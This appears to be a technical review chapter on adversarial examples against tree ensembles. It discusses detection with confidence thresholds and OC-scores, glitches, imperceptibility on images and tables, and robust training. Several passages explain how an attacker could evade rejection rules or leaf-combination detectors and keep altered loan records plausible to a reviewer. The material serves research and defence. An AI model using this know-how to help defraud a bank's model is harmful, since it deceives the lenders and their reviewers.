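On ijcnn1, the classes are also very unequal, with about 90% of the inputs in one class. The forest's accuracy was 93%, not much better than always guessing the common class. Such a forest may have few leaves in which the rare class clearly dominates, so it may seldom predict that class with high confidence. Most attacks on this dataset have to make the forest predict the rare class for a common-class input, so its confidence in those mistakes would also be limited.

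For GROOT, Devos and colleagues found that the twofold and fivefold searches often returned the same altered image, which they attribute to a much smaller space of adversarial examples. A simpler explanation for the digits is that the larger budget allowed little more than the smaller one. GROOT's median there was 0.4, so the two budgets were 0.8 and 2.0, but pixel values and all the useful thresholds lie between 0 and 1.

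### Confident errors among random changes

Veritas searches for the worst altered input it can find, so the experiment shows that confident errors exist within the budget, but not that a random change of the same size would be likely to produce one. For example, in the earlier model with 50 features and one threshold each, moving every feature up or down at random by slightly more than 0.01 flips the prediction about 44% of the time. But the model is 99% confident in the wrong class only if at least 48 of the 50 features move the unfavourable way, which happens about once in 900 billion tries.

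Devos and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random ones that altered the same number of features by the same maximum amount. The random changes switched far fewer leaves overall. The difference was smaller on datasets with few features, such as phoneme, where a random change is more likely to hit a feature that many trees use. The comparison did not measure confidence.

Random changes can also fool a model. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) attacked XGBoost on a network traffic dataset, with every feature rescaled to a standard spread. At a budget of 0.50, optimised changes fooled the model 64.7% of the time, and random noise of the same size did so 26.1% of the time. These figures count every successful change, however unsure the model was afterwards, so noise caused confident errors at most 26.1% of the time, and probably less often.

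For someone worried about measurement error, how often random changes cause mistakes is the important number. An attacker needs only one change that works.

### Rejecting uncertain predictions

Many systems send predictions below a set confidence to a person instead of acting on them. This rule would catch most of the adversarial examples closest to the original input, but it would miss many that involve only somewhat larger changes, because an attacker who knows about the rule can look for an error with higher confidence.

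*Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, a 2023 follow-up by Devos, Perini and colleagues, tested this more directly. It used four attacks on eight datasets, replacing phoneme and spambase with two other tables. The exact search and the leaf-by-leaf search look for small changes, so they produce low-confidence errors. The other two attacks, Veritas and Cube, produce high-confidence errors. Cube makes random changes and keeps those that move the prediction towards the wrong class. It uses only the model's outputs, so an attacker can find high-confidence errors without seeing the trees.

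The table shows how well ambiguity separated altered inputs from ordinary ones, as an average AUC over the datasets.

| Model | Unsure errors | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| GROOT | 0.98 | 0.70 |

Results for confident errors vary widely around their averages, with a standard deviation of 0.21 for XGBoost. On webspam, ambiguity had an AUC of 0.96 over all four attacks for both XGBoost and the forest, so even if it separated the unsure errors perfectly, it must have averaged about 0.92 on the confident ones. The 2022 exceptions also recurred, with forests scoring 0.97 on ijcnn1 and 0.95 on the digits. On the other seven datasets, the overall AUC for XGBoost ranged from 0.74 to 0.88.

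XGBoost's high confidence on ordinary inputs makes the rule of rejecting low-confidence predictions look better than it is. Because few ordinary predictions have low confidence, even a strict threshold rejects few of them, and a low-confidence adversarial example is easy to detect. But a high-confidence error is hard to distinguish from ordinary predictions by its confidence.

An attacker can adapt the exact search by changing one number. If the bank rejects predictions below 90% confidence, the leaf values must add up to −2.2 or less, instead of zero or less. The search then finds the smallest change that produces a wrong answer the bank will accept. In the loan model, the rule increases the size of this change from 0.02 to 0.03. In the model with a hundred thresholds on one feature, the size increases only from 0.0151 to 0.0173.

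The same calculation on trained models would show how much protection a rejection rule gives at any threshold a bank chooses. It would be more informative than fixed budgets of two and five times the median, which show that confident errors exist at those sizes but not how small a change can cause them.

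## Combinations of leaves that training never produced

Confidence depends only on the sum of the leaf values, so two inputs with a score of −5 may have reached entirely different leaves. In 2022, Devos and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples can be detected by the unusual combinations of leaves they reach, and that these combinations are also why such examples exist. The evidence for the detection claim is much stronger than the evidence for the explanation.

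### More combinations than training examples

As the loan model showed, some output configurations (lists of leaves, one per tree) are impossible because no input can meet all their conditions. Devos and colleagues give a smaller example with two trees that test the same feature. The first tree sends values below 3 to leaf 1 and all others to leaf 2. The second sends values below 4 to leaf 1, values from 4 up to 8 to leaf 2, and values of 8 or more to leaf 3. Only four of the six lists are possible:

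| Feature value | Leaf in first tree | Leaf in second tree |
|---|---|---|
| below 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 up to 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 up to 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 or more | 2 | 3 |

Each possible configuration covers one box of inputs (here just an interval), and the model gives every input in the box the same score.

The number of configurations grows quickly with the number of trees. Devos and colleagues counted them for XGBoost models of California house prices, with eight features, trees at most 5 deep and about 20,600 rows of data. The last column below is an upper limit, which the data would reach only if every row had a different configuration.

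| Trees | Possible configurations | Largest share the data could fill |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 62,248 | 33% |
| 7 | 173,826 | 12% |
| 8 | 385,214 | 5% |

The models in their experiments had 20 to 100 trees, so the training data can have filled only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of leaves. We can't infer from this how often a new input lands in an empty one. Every box counts equally in that fraction, but many may be so thin, or so unlike any real house, that no ordinary input falls into them.

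### The two hypotheses

Devos and colleagues hypothesize that certain minimal changes to an input replace many of the leaves it reaches, and that this flips the prediction. They also hypothesize that the resulting combination of leaves is highly unusual compared with those produced by the training data.

They reason from how trees learn. Training chooses splits that separate the classes, so most leaves strongly favour one class, and a correctly classified input mostly reaches leaves that favour its own class. An attack replaces enough of these leaves to change which class the sum favours, but keeps the rest. Real inputs of either class seldom produce the resulting mixture.

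A prediction can't change unless at least one leaf does, so part of the many-leaves hypothesis is true by definition. The earlier comparison with random changes of equal size tests whether many leaves change. Devos and colleagues made this comparison on 100 correctly classified test inputs from each of five folds, and the adversarial changes switched far more leaves overall. Bigger changes switched more leaves in both groups, but the increase was steeper for adversarial changes.

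The contrast was weaker on datasets with few features. Cascioli and colleagues found that adversarial examples for tree ensembles tend to alter the same fairly small set of features. When a dataset has hundreds of features, a random choice of features would usually miss that set.

The design of the comparison somewhat favours the hypothesis, because an adversarial change must switch leaves to flip the prediction and a random change need not. A stricter test would use random changes that also flip the prediction. The hypothesis also can't hold for every input, because an input with a score of 0.1 may need only one switch. It is most convincing for confident predictions, whose large margins usually take many switches to overcome.

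### Measuring distance from known combinations

To test the unusual-combination hypothesis, Devos and colleagues needed a measure of how unusual a configuration is. Their "OC-score" compares the configuration of a new input $x$ with those of training examples and counts the trees in which the leaves differ:

$$\text{OC-score}(x) = \min_{o \in R} \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[\,l_m(x) \neq o_m\,\right]$$

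Here $M$ is the number of trees, $l_m(x)$ is the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $m$, and $o_m$ is the leaf that a training example reaches in that tree. The set $R$ contains the leaf configurations of correctly classified training examples from the class that the model predicts for $x$. A score of 0 means that one of those examples reached the same leaf as $x$ in every tree.

In the loan model, the closest adversarial example has an income just below 0.60 and a time at address just below 0.44. It reaches the leaves −1.6, +1.5 and −1.5. Suppose all correctly classified defaulters in the training data reached either −1.6, −1.5 and −1.5, or −1.6, −1.5 and +1.4. The adversarial example differs from the first combination in one tree and from the second in two, so its OC-score is 1.

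Devos and colleagues compared the OC-score with four other ways of flagging adversarial examples:

- ambiguity, which flags low confidence
- the local outlier factor, which flags inputs in regions where data are sparse
- an isolation forest, which cuts up the data at random and flags inputs that end up alone after only a few cuts
- ML-LOO, a method from neural-network research, which sets each feature to zero in turn and flags inputs for which the effects on the model's probability vary widely

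The table gives average AUCs from the 2023 experiment by Devos and colleagues, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | XGBoost, unsure errors | XGBoost, confident errors | Forest, unsure errors | Forest, confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-score | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Ambiguity | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
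| ML-LOO | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The OC-score is the only method that works well in all four columns. Averaged over the four attacks, it was the best or tied for best on every dataset for XGBoost, forests and GROOT. Its lowest AUC for XGBoost was 0.90, on higgs.

The poor results of the two outlier detectors also support the hypothesis. Both look for unusual feature values, and on unsure errors they did little better than guessing. Most of these altered inputs therefore seem to look ordinary as lists of features and unusual only as lists of leaves. (Both detectors ran with default settings, and on the larger datasets the local outlier factor learned from at most 20,000 examples, so a better-tuned version might do somewhat better.)

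Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, a separate group, tested the OC-score in their 2025 paper *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*. They used traffic from the internal networks of two cars and ensembles of 254 trees that recognise malicious messages. The OC-score caught practically all the adversarial messages and wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the others. However, the ensembles' accuracy on unaltered traffic rounded to 100%, so the classes in these datasets were unusually easy to separate. The researchers also assumed Devos and colleagues' hypothesis and did not test it as an explanation.

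### Ordinary inputs can be new too

In a large ensemble, most ordinary test inputs, not just altered ones, may produce combinations of leaves that never occurred in training. If the model classifies nearly all of those inputs correctly, an unseen combination alone explains very little about why tiny changes fool it.

A rough calculation shows how easily a new input could reach a combination of leaves that training never produced. The 2023 housing model had 100 trees. Suppose a new house has a 97% chance of reaching the same leaf as its most similar training example in any one tree, independently of the other trees. The chance that they match in all 100 trees is $0.97^{100}$, about 5%. Real trees reuse features and thresholds, so a match in one tree makes a match in another more likely, and the true figure could be much higher. Even so, matches across all 100 trees may well be uncommon.

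The model can still be right about a house whose combination of leaves never occurred in training. If 97 of the house's 100 leaves match those of a similar house, the two scores will usually be close. An ensemble generalises partly by combining leaves in new ways.

The new house and an adversarial example can both produce new combinations of leaves, so distance from the training data distinguishes them better than novelty does. The house might land in a different leaf from its nearest training example in 3 trees, while an adversarial example might do so in 40. The high AUCs mean that adversarial examples are usually farther from their nearest training example than ordinary inputs are.

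Devos and colleagues also repeated the test with only 10% of the correctly classified training examples in the comparison set. Many ordinary inputs must have lost their exact match, unless most configurations had many duplicates. Yet the AUC fell only slightly, so the method doesn't seem to rely on exact matches.

### Does the unusual combination cause the error?

A detector can work well by picking up a side effect of an attack, but unusual combinations of leaves could plausibly cause errors. Boosting sets each leaf value to correct the scores of the training examples that reach that leaf, given the leaves they reached in earlier trees. If no example ever reached a certain combination, nothing in training checked whether its leaf values added up to a sensible score.

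A theorem in the 2023 paper shows that, on average, inputs with unlikely configurations have higher OC-scores than other inputs. A configuration is "unlikely" if an ordinary input has only a small chance of landing in its box. To apply the theorem to attacks, Devos and colleagues have to assume that adversarial examples use such configurations. The theorem therefore explains why detection should work if that assumption is true, but it can't show that the assumption is true.

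A high OC-score may mean that the leaves fit the predicted class badly, rather than that their combination is new, because the method compares each input only with examples of the predicted class. If the model takes an altered 4 for a 2, the method compares the image only with real 2s. The image probably still shares many leaves with the original 4, which puts it far from any real 2, even if some real 4 has a very similar configuration. Comparing each input with training examples of both classes would help to distinguish these explanations.

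*Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), by the same two researchers as the car study, describes a detector that uses a different clue. It maps regions around known inputs where an attacker's permitted changes would flip the prediction, then flags new inputs in or near those regions. Detection doesn't depend on how unusual the leaves are, yet its performance was at least 98% in four case studies. If both clues identify adversarial examples, success with one of them can't establish why the model was fooled.

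A confident error doesn't require an unseen combination of leaves. In the loan model, changes of just over 0.03 move the applicant to the leaves −1.6, −1.5 and −1.5, and the model predicts default with 99% confidence. A real defaulter with an income of 0.10, a debt of 0.90 and a time at address of 0.05 reaches the same three leaves, so the altered applicant's OC-score is 0. Yet the two people have little in common beyond being on the same side of three thresholds. The error is possible because the thresholds are close to the applicant and the leaves beyond them cover a wide range of people.

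Large trained ensembles evidently don't behave like this very often, since the OC-score reached an AUC of 0.97 on XGBoost's confident errors. But none of the four attacks tried to avoid the detector, and an attacker could adapt the exact search to do so. The number of leaves that an altered input shares with a given training example is a sum of the program's leaf variables, so requiring a minimum number of shared leaves adds only one linear constraint. Solving the program once for each training example of the target class would give the smallest change that both fools the model and gets past the detector. If that change were only slightly larger than the smallest change that fools the model alone, unusual combinations could hardly be the main cause of the model's weakness.

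### Glitches and missing training data

Errors may also arise where no training examples have similar feature values. The 2025 study of glitches, which are brief reversals of the output as one feature rises, has some evidence of this. Chandra and colleagues sampled 2,200 test points from ijcnn1 and looked for prediction changes within a distance of 0.004. They found 258 of these "robustness violations" in a model with robust training and checked the training examples near each one. The table also gives the results for the model's ordinary counterpart.

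| Nearby training examples | Robustly trained model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Some with different labels | 35 | 133 |
| All with the same label | 137 | 217 |
| None to compare | 86 | 46 |
| Total | 258 | 396 |

Where nearby examples have different labels, the true boundary between the classes may run through the area, so a change of prediction may be right. A change is harder to justify when all the neighbours have the same label. We would expect these cases if the unusual-combination hypothesis were right, since the prediction changes even though the features are close to known data. A lack of nearby data could explain only the 86 cases with no neighbours to compare, which is a third of the total and 12% for the ordinary model.

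There is reason to doubt these proportions. The same analysis covers an ordinary 1,000-tree model that appears to be the one for handwritten 2s and 6s. For that model, 2,341 of 2,352 violations reportedly had training examples with different labels within 0.004, or about one brightness level. It is very hard to believe that thousands of test points lie that close, in every pixel, to both a 2 and a 6. The study may have used a looser definition of "nearby" for training examples than the one it states, which could also affect the ijcnn1 figures.

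Glitches are much rarer than robustness violations. Around the same ijcnn1 points, Chandra and colleagues found 34 glitches in the robustly trained model and 31 in the ordinary one. When they searched the whole input space, they found glitches in nearly every model they tried.

The breast-cancer glitch that three oncologists confirmed as an anomaly came from such a search. As the measure of concave points rose from 0.0507 to 0.0526, the predicted likelihood of cancer fell from 80% to 29%, then rose to 71% at 0.0539. The input can't describe a real lump, because one of its fixed features is a standard error of −0.6, and standard errors can't be negative. Its values for the largest radius and perimeter are also inconsistent, since even a perfect circle with a radius of 16.84 has a perimeter of about 106, above the 91.74 given. More realistic values might reach the same leaves, because a tree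 only checks which side of a threshold a value is on. The published example shows a fault in the model, but real patients may never trigger it.

Chandra and colleagues conjecture that most glitches come from a lack of training data in some parts of the input space, but say they have not yet confirmed this by experiment. The breast-cancer case fits the conjecture but adds little support. With more than 20 features, almost all of the input space has no training examples, so a search of the whole space would probably find glitches there whatever their cause. A real test would be to delete the training examples from one region, retrain the model and check whether new glitches appear there.

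### Counting sensitive regions

The searches described so far look for single examples. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, May 2026) presents a way to estimate how many regions of the input space are sensitive to small changes.

The thresholds that the trees use for a feature divide its range into intervals, and a region is one interval from each feature. Each region has a single output configuration, but several regions can share the same one because an input isn't tested against every threshold on its way through the trees. The loan model has 36 regions but only 17 possible configurations.

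The user picks the features that may change, the number of thresholds they may cross and a minimum gap in the score. A region is sensitive if a permitted move from it leads to a region whose score differs by more than the gap. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with two trees that have two thresholds on each of two features, which makes nine regions. Only the first feature may change, it may cross only one threshold, and the minimum gap is 80. Only two of the nine regions are sensitive. They are neighbours with scores of −15 and 70, which differ by 85.

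This differs from an adversarial example in two ways. The score has to move by more than the gap, but the predicted class need not change. Distance is the number of thresholds crossed, regardless of their spacing. Most of Naik and colleagues' tests allowed one crossing and used a gap of 2. With those settings, the earlier model with a hundred thresholds on one feature would have no sensitive regions, because crossing one threshold moves its score by only 0.1. Yet a change of 1.5% can flip a prediction that the model makes with 99.3% confidence.

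The count also doesn't depend on the training data, so a region full of real inputs counts the same as an empty one. This means it can't show whether sensitivity is more common where data are missing. Counting regions with and without training examples separately would help answer that, at least for small models. The current method solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems within half an hour each, and fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds.

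Naik and colleagues also used the count to study regularization, which penalizes complex models during training. On census data, a stronger penalty on the size of the leaf values reduced the number of sensitive regions and hardly affected accuracy. They take this as a sign that regularized models overfit less. But the penalty shrinks the leaf values, which makes it harder for any move to exceed the study's fixed gap of 0.5. Halving every leaf value in a finished model would lower the count in the same way without moving the decision boundary.

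## When a small change is also hard to notice

The distances in the earlier sections measure how far feature values move, not whether anyone would notice. On images, a change with a small largest-change norm is usually hard to see, because the norm limits how much every pixel can change. At a size of 0.01, no pixel gets lighter or darker by more than 1% of the range from black to white. A table has no picture to inspect, and a change of 0.005 can be routine in one column and impossible in another.

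### Sizes in grey levels

Most image files store a grey pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so multiplying a perturbation's size by 255 converts it to grey levels. The table shows, in grey levels, the median minimal perturbations that Devos and colleagues measured and the fivefold budgets they used to find confident errors.

| Model and images | Median | Grey levels | Five times the median | Grey levels |
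|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, digits 2 or 4 | 0.032 | 8 | 0.16 | 41 |
| XGBoost, pullover or coat | 0.016 | 4 | 0.08 | 20 |
| Forest, digits 2 or 4 | 0.0098 | 2.5 | 0.049 | 12 |
| Forest, pullover or coat | 0.04 | 10 | 0.20 | 51 |

Few people would notice a pixel that is 4 or 8 levels off. Devos and colleagues also call the changes in XGBoost's fivefold examples "tiny", but that is harder to defend, because a change of 41 levels is 16% of the way from black to white. Although the budget is only an upper limit, a search for the most confident error tends to use nearly all of it.

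The researchers say the altered pixels are hard to see in the clothing images and the 4s, but they do not say this about the 2s, which had the same limit on changes as the 4s. The remark is their own impression, which they did not test with viewers. It supports calling the larger changes inconspicuous in some pictures, which is a weaker claim than calling them tiny.

Above each altered digit in their paper, Andriushchenko and Hein printed the size of the change. For normally trained trees, many of the changes were between 0.004 and 0.020, or one to five grey levels. A few were far larger, up to 0.504, about half the brightness range. Andriushchenko and Hein suspect that for some of these digits, their attack, a random search followed by a binary search, may have missed much smaller changes that would also have fooled the model.

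Saving an image rounds each pixel to a whole level, which can erase changes of less than one level. If an attack moves a pixel from level 3 to 2.6, rounding returns it to 3. If the attack moves it to 2.4, rounding takes it to 2, and the attack still works if the tree's threshold is at 2.5. The forest's median of 2.5 levels on the digits would therefore become 3 levels in a saved file. An attacker can avoid the rounding problem by searching only whole levels.

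### When the norm and the eye disagree

A limit on the number of altered pixels doesn't restrict how much each one can change. Turning one pixel white in the middle of a black background changes only one of 784 features, but anyone would see it.

The sum of changes is ambiguous in the same way. The boosted model for 2s and 6s that Chen and colleagues trained needed an average total change of 0.721. An attacker could spend that total on one pixel, which would move by 184 levels, or on a hundred pixels, which would each move by less than 2. The first would leave an obvious speck and the second would probably be invisible, but the norm gives both the same size. (Whether both would fool the model depends on where its thresholds are.)

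Researchers disagree about whether an adversarial example has to be hard to see. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) contrasts definitions that require an imperceptible change with attacks that place a visible patch on part of an image. It also cites a 2018 finding by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter that the usual norms are a poor guide to visual similarity. For example, two rotated copies of one picture look alike to a person but can be far apart under a norm.

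Trees that test individual pixels are especially vulnerable to changes of this kind. Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted trees to tell a speed-limit sign from a roadworks sign. The normally trained model had an error of only 0.9%, although it relied on just a few pixels. They warn that shifting the images by several pixels would completely ruin its performance. A viewer might hardly notice such a shift, but it could be a very large change under the largest-change norm, because pixels at the edges of the sign's shapes would jump from dark to light.

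### Why attacks on trees alter few pixels

Attacks on tree ensembles make sparse changes to an image, even under the largest-change norm, which limits how far each pixel can move but not how many pixels can move. Andriushchenko and Hein explain this for ensembles of one-split trees. Only some pixels have a threshold within reach that lowers the score when the pixel crosses it, and moving any other pixel doesn't help the attacker. Against a linear model, an attack under the same norm would add faint noise all over the image, because moving any pixel with a non-zero weight can lower the score.

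For deeper trees, the size of the model limits how many pixels an attacker must change. The digit models of Devos and colleagues had 50 trees of depth 5, so any image passes at most 250 comparisons. If an altered image fools such a model, the prediction depends only on the pixels in those comparisons, and the attacker can restore all the others, at least 534 of the 784, without changing it. The number of necessary changes should be much lower than 250, because trees often test the same pixel and most original values already satisfy the comparisons.

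An attack won't necessarily undo changes to pixels that no tree tests, since they don't affect the largest-change norm. Andriushchenko and Hein removed these changes before printing their pictures. Anyone judging visibility from raw attack output could see more noise than the attack needs.

### Plain backgrounds and patterned cloth

A change to a pixel is easier to notice in a plain area than in a patterned one. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier measure for images that divides a change by the standard deviation of brightness in the surrounding area. A change of 8 levels is 0.2 standard deviations on patterned cloth with a standard deviation of 40 levels, but 4 standard deviations on a nearly plain area with a standard deviation of 2.

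This measure overstates how noticeable small changes are on the black background of a handwritten digit. The standard deviation there is zero, so any change counts as infinitely large, but a pixel at level 8 is barely distinguishable from black on many screens. A pixel at level 41 is a dark grey dot, and a few of them scattered around a digit would look like dirt on the image.

This may partly explain why Devos and colleagues found the altered pixels hard to see in every clothing image but not in every digit. However, their pictures can't isolate the effect of the pattern, because XGBoost's budgets were also half as large for clothing as for digits.

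In the traffic-sign images, Andriushchenko and Hein could see the changes mostly in signs with natural contrast, and found them harder to spot in low-contrast photographs. By the measure based on standard deviations, changes of equal size should be easier to see in low-contrast photographs. But the changes to these images varied in size, from about 12 grey levels to more than 130 for normal trees, and a low-contrast photograph may need a smaller change because its pixel values lie closer together.

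### The same features again and again

Attacks on one model tend to change the same features. Cascioli and colleagues created 10,000 adversarial examples with the exact search and counted how often each feature changed. In the two datasets they plotted, MNIST and webspam, fewer than 10% of the features each changed in more than 5% of the examples. On MNIST, that is fewer than 79 pixels.

To speed up later attacks, one program ranks features by how often earlier attacks changed them, freezes all but the highest-ranked, and removes the tree branches that the frozen values make unreachable. It starts with a small share of the features free to change and adds more, up to 40%, if the restricted search fails too often. Across ten datasets, two kinds of ensemble and two attacks, it left an average of 19.1% of the features free. The restricted search missed a possible adversarial example for only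 6.4% of inputs.

The pattern could help a defender who sees many inputs, because a thousand altered records would show unusual shifts in the same few columns even if each one looks ordinary. An attacker could also use it to learn which columns matter and then check whether anyone verifies them.

Cascioli and colleagues also printed some of the altered digits. Those from the exact search looked more like the originals than those from the search for confident errors. This is expected, because XGBoost's average change on MNIST was about 2 grey levels in the exact search and 74 in the search for confident errors. Freezing most of the pixels made little visible difference.

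### What an expert would check in a table

Most people can tell whether an image looks altered, but judging a row of numbers takes expert knowledge. Ballet and colleagues consider a bank customer who puts false information on a loan application. A bank employee reviewing it will look closely at a few important entries, such as income, and barely glance at the others. The customer should therefore change only the others, even if that takes larger changes.

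They turn this into a weighted norm:

$$d(r) = \sqrt{\sum_j (v_j\, r_j)^2}$$

Here $r_j$ is the change to feature $j$ and $v_j$ is a weight for how closely an expert would check that feature. Suppose income has a weight of 0.8 and the number of pets has 0.05. Moving income by 0.02 then counts as 0.016, while moving the number of pets by 0.20 counts as only 0.010. The second change is ten times larger but supposedly less noticeable.

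Ballet and colleagues tested LowProFool, an attack based on this norm, on neural networks for four credit datasets. It fooled them on 86% to 97% of the records. On data about credit-card defaults, its average change had a Euclidean length of 0.061, compared with 0.023 for DeepFool, an attack designed to find the shortest change. With the weights applied, LowProFool's average change was smaller, at 0.002 compared with 0.005 for DeepFool.

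No expert took part in the experiment, so each feature was weighted by its correlation with the outcome, a rough substitute for the attention an expert would give it. A clerk might well question a loan application that lists forty pets, even if the number of pets correlates only weakly with repayment. The experiment also treated whole-number features as continuous and dropped categories with no natural order, so it did not account for some of the most obvious ways a table can look wrong.

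LowProFool follows the slope of the model's output, so it can't attack trees directly. But its weights would be easy to add to the exact search for tree ensembles, because that search already describes each feature's change as a linear expression, and multiplying by a fixed weight keeps it linear. The solver could then find the least noticeable change, as measured by either the largest weighted change or the sum of weighted changes.

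### Seven properties of an unnoticed change

He et al. argue that distance alone is too narrow a test of whether a change to tabular data is hard to notice, and they propose seven properties. The examples in the table below are invented.

| Property | Question | Example of a problem in a loan record |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | How large is the change under the usual norms? | Income is 40,000 euros lower |
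| Sparsity | How many features changed? | Every number on the form is different |
| Deviation | Does the change fit the way features vary together? | Income rises while tax paid falls |
| Sensitivity | How large is the change compared with each feature's usual spread? | A fee that is almost always 20 euros becomes 35 |
| Immutability | Did something change that should stay fixed? | The date of birth is different |
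| Feasibility | Is every value possible? | The applicant is 200 years old |
| Feature interdependency | Do related entries still agree? | Age is 30 but the age group is "over 45" |

The first four properties have numerical measures. He and colleagues measure deviation with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0, but raising one and lowering the other gives about 4.5. The Euclidean length is 1.4 in both cases. For the last three, someone who knows the subject has to decide which changes are acceptable.

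He and colleagues then ran five attacks on logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a small neural network. They left out XGBoost because all five attacks need slopes. The attacks altered almost all of the numerical features, including nearly all 30 in a breast-cancer dataset. When DeepFool attacked the neural network on census data, it changed the person's race in 10% of the altered records and marital status in 17%. In a dataset on reoffending, it changed one person's age from 80 to 18 but left the age group at "greater than 45".

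They conclude that people notice changes to tables more readily than changes to images. That may be true of these attacks, but it doesn't apply to boosted trees. On a diabetes dataset, DeepFool's average largest change was 0.19 for logistic regression, while Zhang and colleagues found an exact average of 0.056 for XGBoost. Part of the gap comes from the choice of norm, because DeepFool minimises Euclidean length. There is also less reason for an attack on trees to alter every column. An attack on a boosted model might therefore be harder to notice than attacks on these three models, as judged by several of the seven properties.

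### A step of 0.005 in a loan record

XGBoost's median on the higgs particle-physics data was 0.0051. Suppose a loan model were equally fragile and an attacker could move every column by 0.005 of its range. The table shows what this would mean for the loan applicant from the earlier sections, with two extra columns.

| Column | Range | Applicant | Step of 0.005 | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
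| Yearly income | 20,000 to 120,000 euros | 82,000 | 500 euros | Yes |
| Debt | 0 to 50,000 euros | 15,000 | 250 euros | Yes |
| Time at address | 0 to 20 years | 9 | About five weeks | Not if the bank records whole years |
| Recent credit checks | 0 to 10 | 2 | One twentieth of a check | No |
| Self-employed | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.005 | No |
| Debt divided by income | 0 to 1 | 0.183 | 0.005 | Only if it matches debt and income |

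Whether a bank employee notices a small change to a table depends heavily on what they can compare it with. An income of 81,500 euros is as believable as one of 82,000, so nobody reading the form alone would object to it, but an employee who compared the form with a payslip would find the difference at once.

The number of credit checks can't change by less than one, and a change of one is 0.1 on the rescaled range, twenty times the permitted step. Employment status can change only by a full 1. If the bank uses a separate yes-or-no column for each kind of employment, two columns have to change together.

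Linked columns can expose a change that looks harmless by itself. If the attacker lowers income by 500 euros and raises debt by 250, the ratio of debt to income should rise from 0.183 to 0.187. A simple program can detect that the ratio is still 0.183. Correcting it takes a further change of 0.004, which is within the limit. But if the ratios in the data ran only from 0 to 0.5, the same correction would count as 0.008 and exceed the limit.

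Such rules can increase the distance to the nearest successful change. In the three-tree loan model, the smallest successful change was 0.02, which lowered income to just below 80,000 euros and time at address to just below 8.8 years. If the bank records whole years, the time has to drop from 9 to 8, a change of 0.05. The attacker can make a smaller change by lowering the income and raising the debt by 1,500 euros to 16,500, without changing the time at address. The smallest distance therefore rises from 0.02 to 0.03.

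Adding rules can never shorten the distance, because a search without rules already covers every valid altered record. For tables with whole numbers, categories or linked columns, a real attacker therefore needs a change at least as large as the smallest one found by an unrestricted exact search.

### Attacks that keep records valid

Recent attacks follow such rules and still succeed against boosted trees. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) presents one that needs only the model's predicted class. The attack ranks features by their estimated influence on the prediction, alters them until the predicted class changes, and then moves the values as close to the original as it can while keeping the new class. After each edit, it adjusts the record to keep numbers within their ranges, whole numbers whole and categories valid.

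On a credit-card approval dataset, the attack succeeded against XGBoost 95.8% of the time, CatBoost 96.1% and a random forest 95.9%. The three models had correctly classified about 80% to 82% of the unaltered records. On forest-cover data, the attack succeeded against XGBoost 96.4% of the time.

These rates don't show that small valid changes are enough to fool the model. The attack could take up to ten steps of size 0.1, and it averaged ten on the credit data. The results include success rates and step counts but not the size of the final changes. The valid-record attack by Djilani and colleagues, which allows changes of size up to 0.5, has a similar limitation.

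An altered record can also be valid but have a different correct answer from the original. Kazoom and colleagues report 100% attack success against XGBoost on two datasets where this is a serious problem. In one, the model predicts whether a balance tips left, tips right or stays level, given the weights and their distances from the centre. In the other, it predicts whether a finished game of noughts and crosses is a win for crosses. Moving a weight can change which way the balance tips, and changing one square can undo a win, so the model may have classified some of the altered records correctly even though they count as successful attacks.

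## What robust training shows about the cause

If thresholds close to the data make tree ensembles easy to fool, choosing splits differently should increase the boundary distance. Since 2016, researchers have tried several ways of training trees to resist small changes. The results mostly support this explanation, but they vary widely between datasets, and most of the methods also change things other than the position of the thresholds.

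### Scoring a split by its worst case

The ordinary gain of a split ignores how close the training examples are to the threshold. Chen and colleagues replaced it with a robust score. The user picks a size $\varepsilon$, the most that an attacker may change any feature. An attacker could then push any training example within $\varepsilon$ of a threshold to the other side. The robust score is the lowest gain that could result from moving any of these examples, and training picks the split with the highest robust score.

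Finding the lowest gain exactly is impractical. Forty doubtful examples allow about a trillion arrangements, and training would have to repeat the search for every candidate threshold. Chen and colleagues therefore check only four arrangements and take the lowest gain among them.

Suppose a node holds five negative and five positive examples, all with a current probability of 0.5. A threshold separates the classes perfectly, but two examples of each class lie within $\varepsilon$ of it. With $\lambda = 1$ and no per-split penalty, the four gains are:

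| Doubtful examples | Left side | Right side | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay where they are | 5 negative | 5 positive | 2.78 |
| All go right | 3 negative | 2 negative, 5 positive | 1.05 |
| All go left | 5 negative, 2 positive | 3 positive | 1.05 |
| Swap sides | 3 negative, 2 positive | 2 negative, 3 positive | 0.11 |

The perfect split's robust score is 0.11. If a threshold on another feature puts one example of each class on the wrong side but no examples lie within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold, the gain is 1.00 in all four cases. Robust training would therefore choose this imperfect split, although ordinary training would choose the perfect one.

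In this example the swap is the worst of all 16 possible arrangements, but in general the four cases can miss the worst one, so the method gives no guarantee about the finished model. It also evaluates splits one node at a time. A chosen split may still have a few examples close to its threshold, and if the same example is close to a threshold in many trees, the effects add up.

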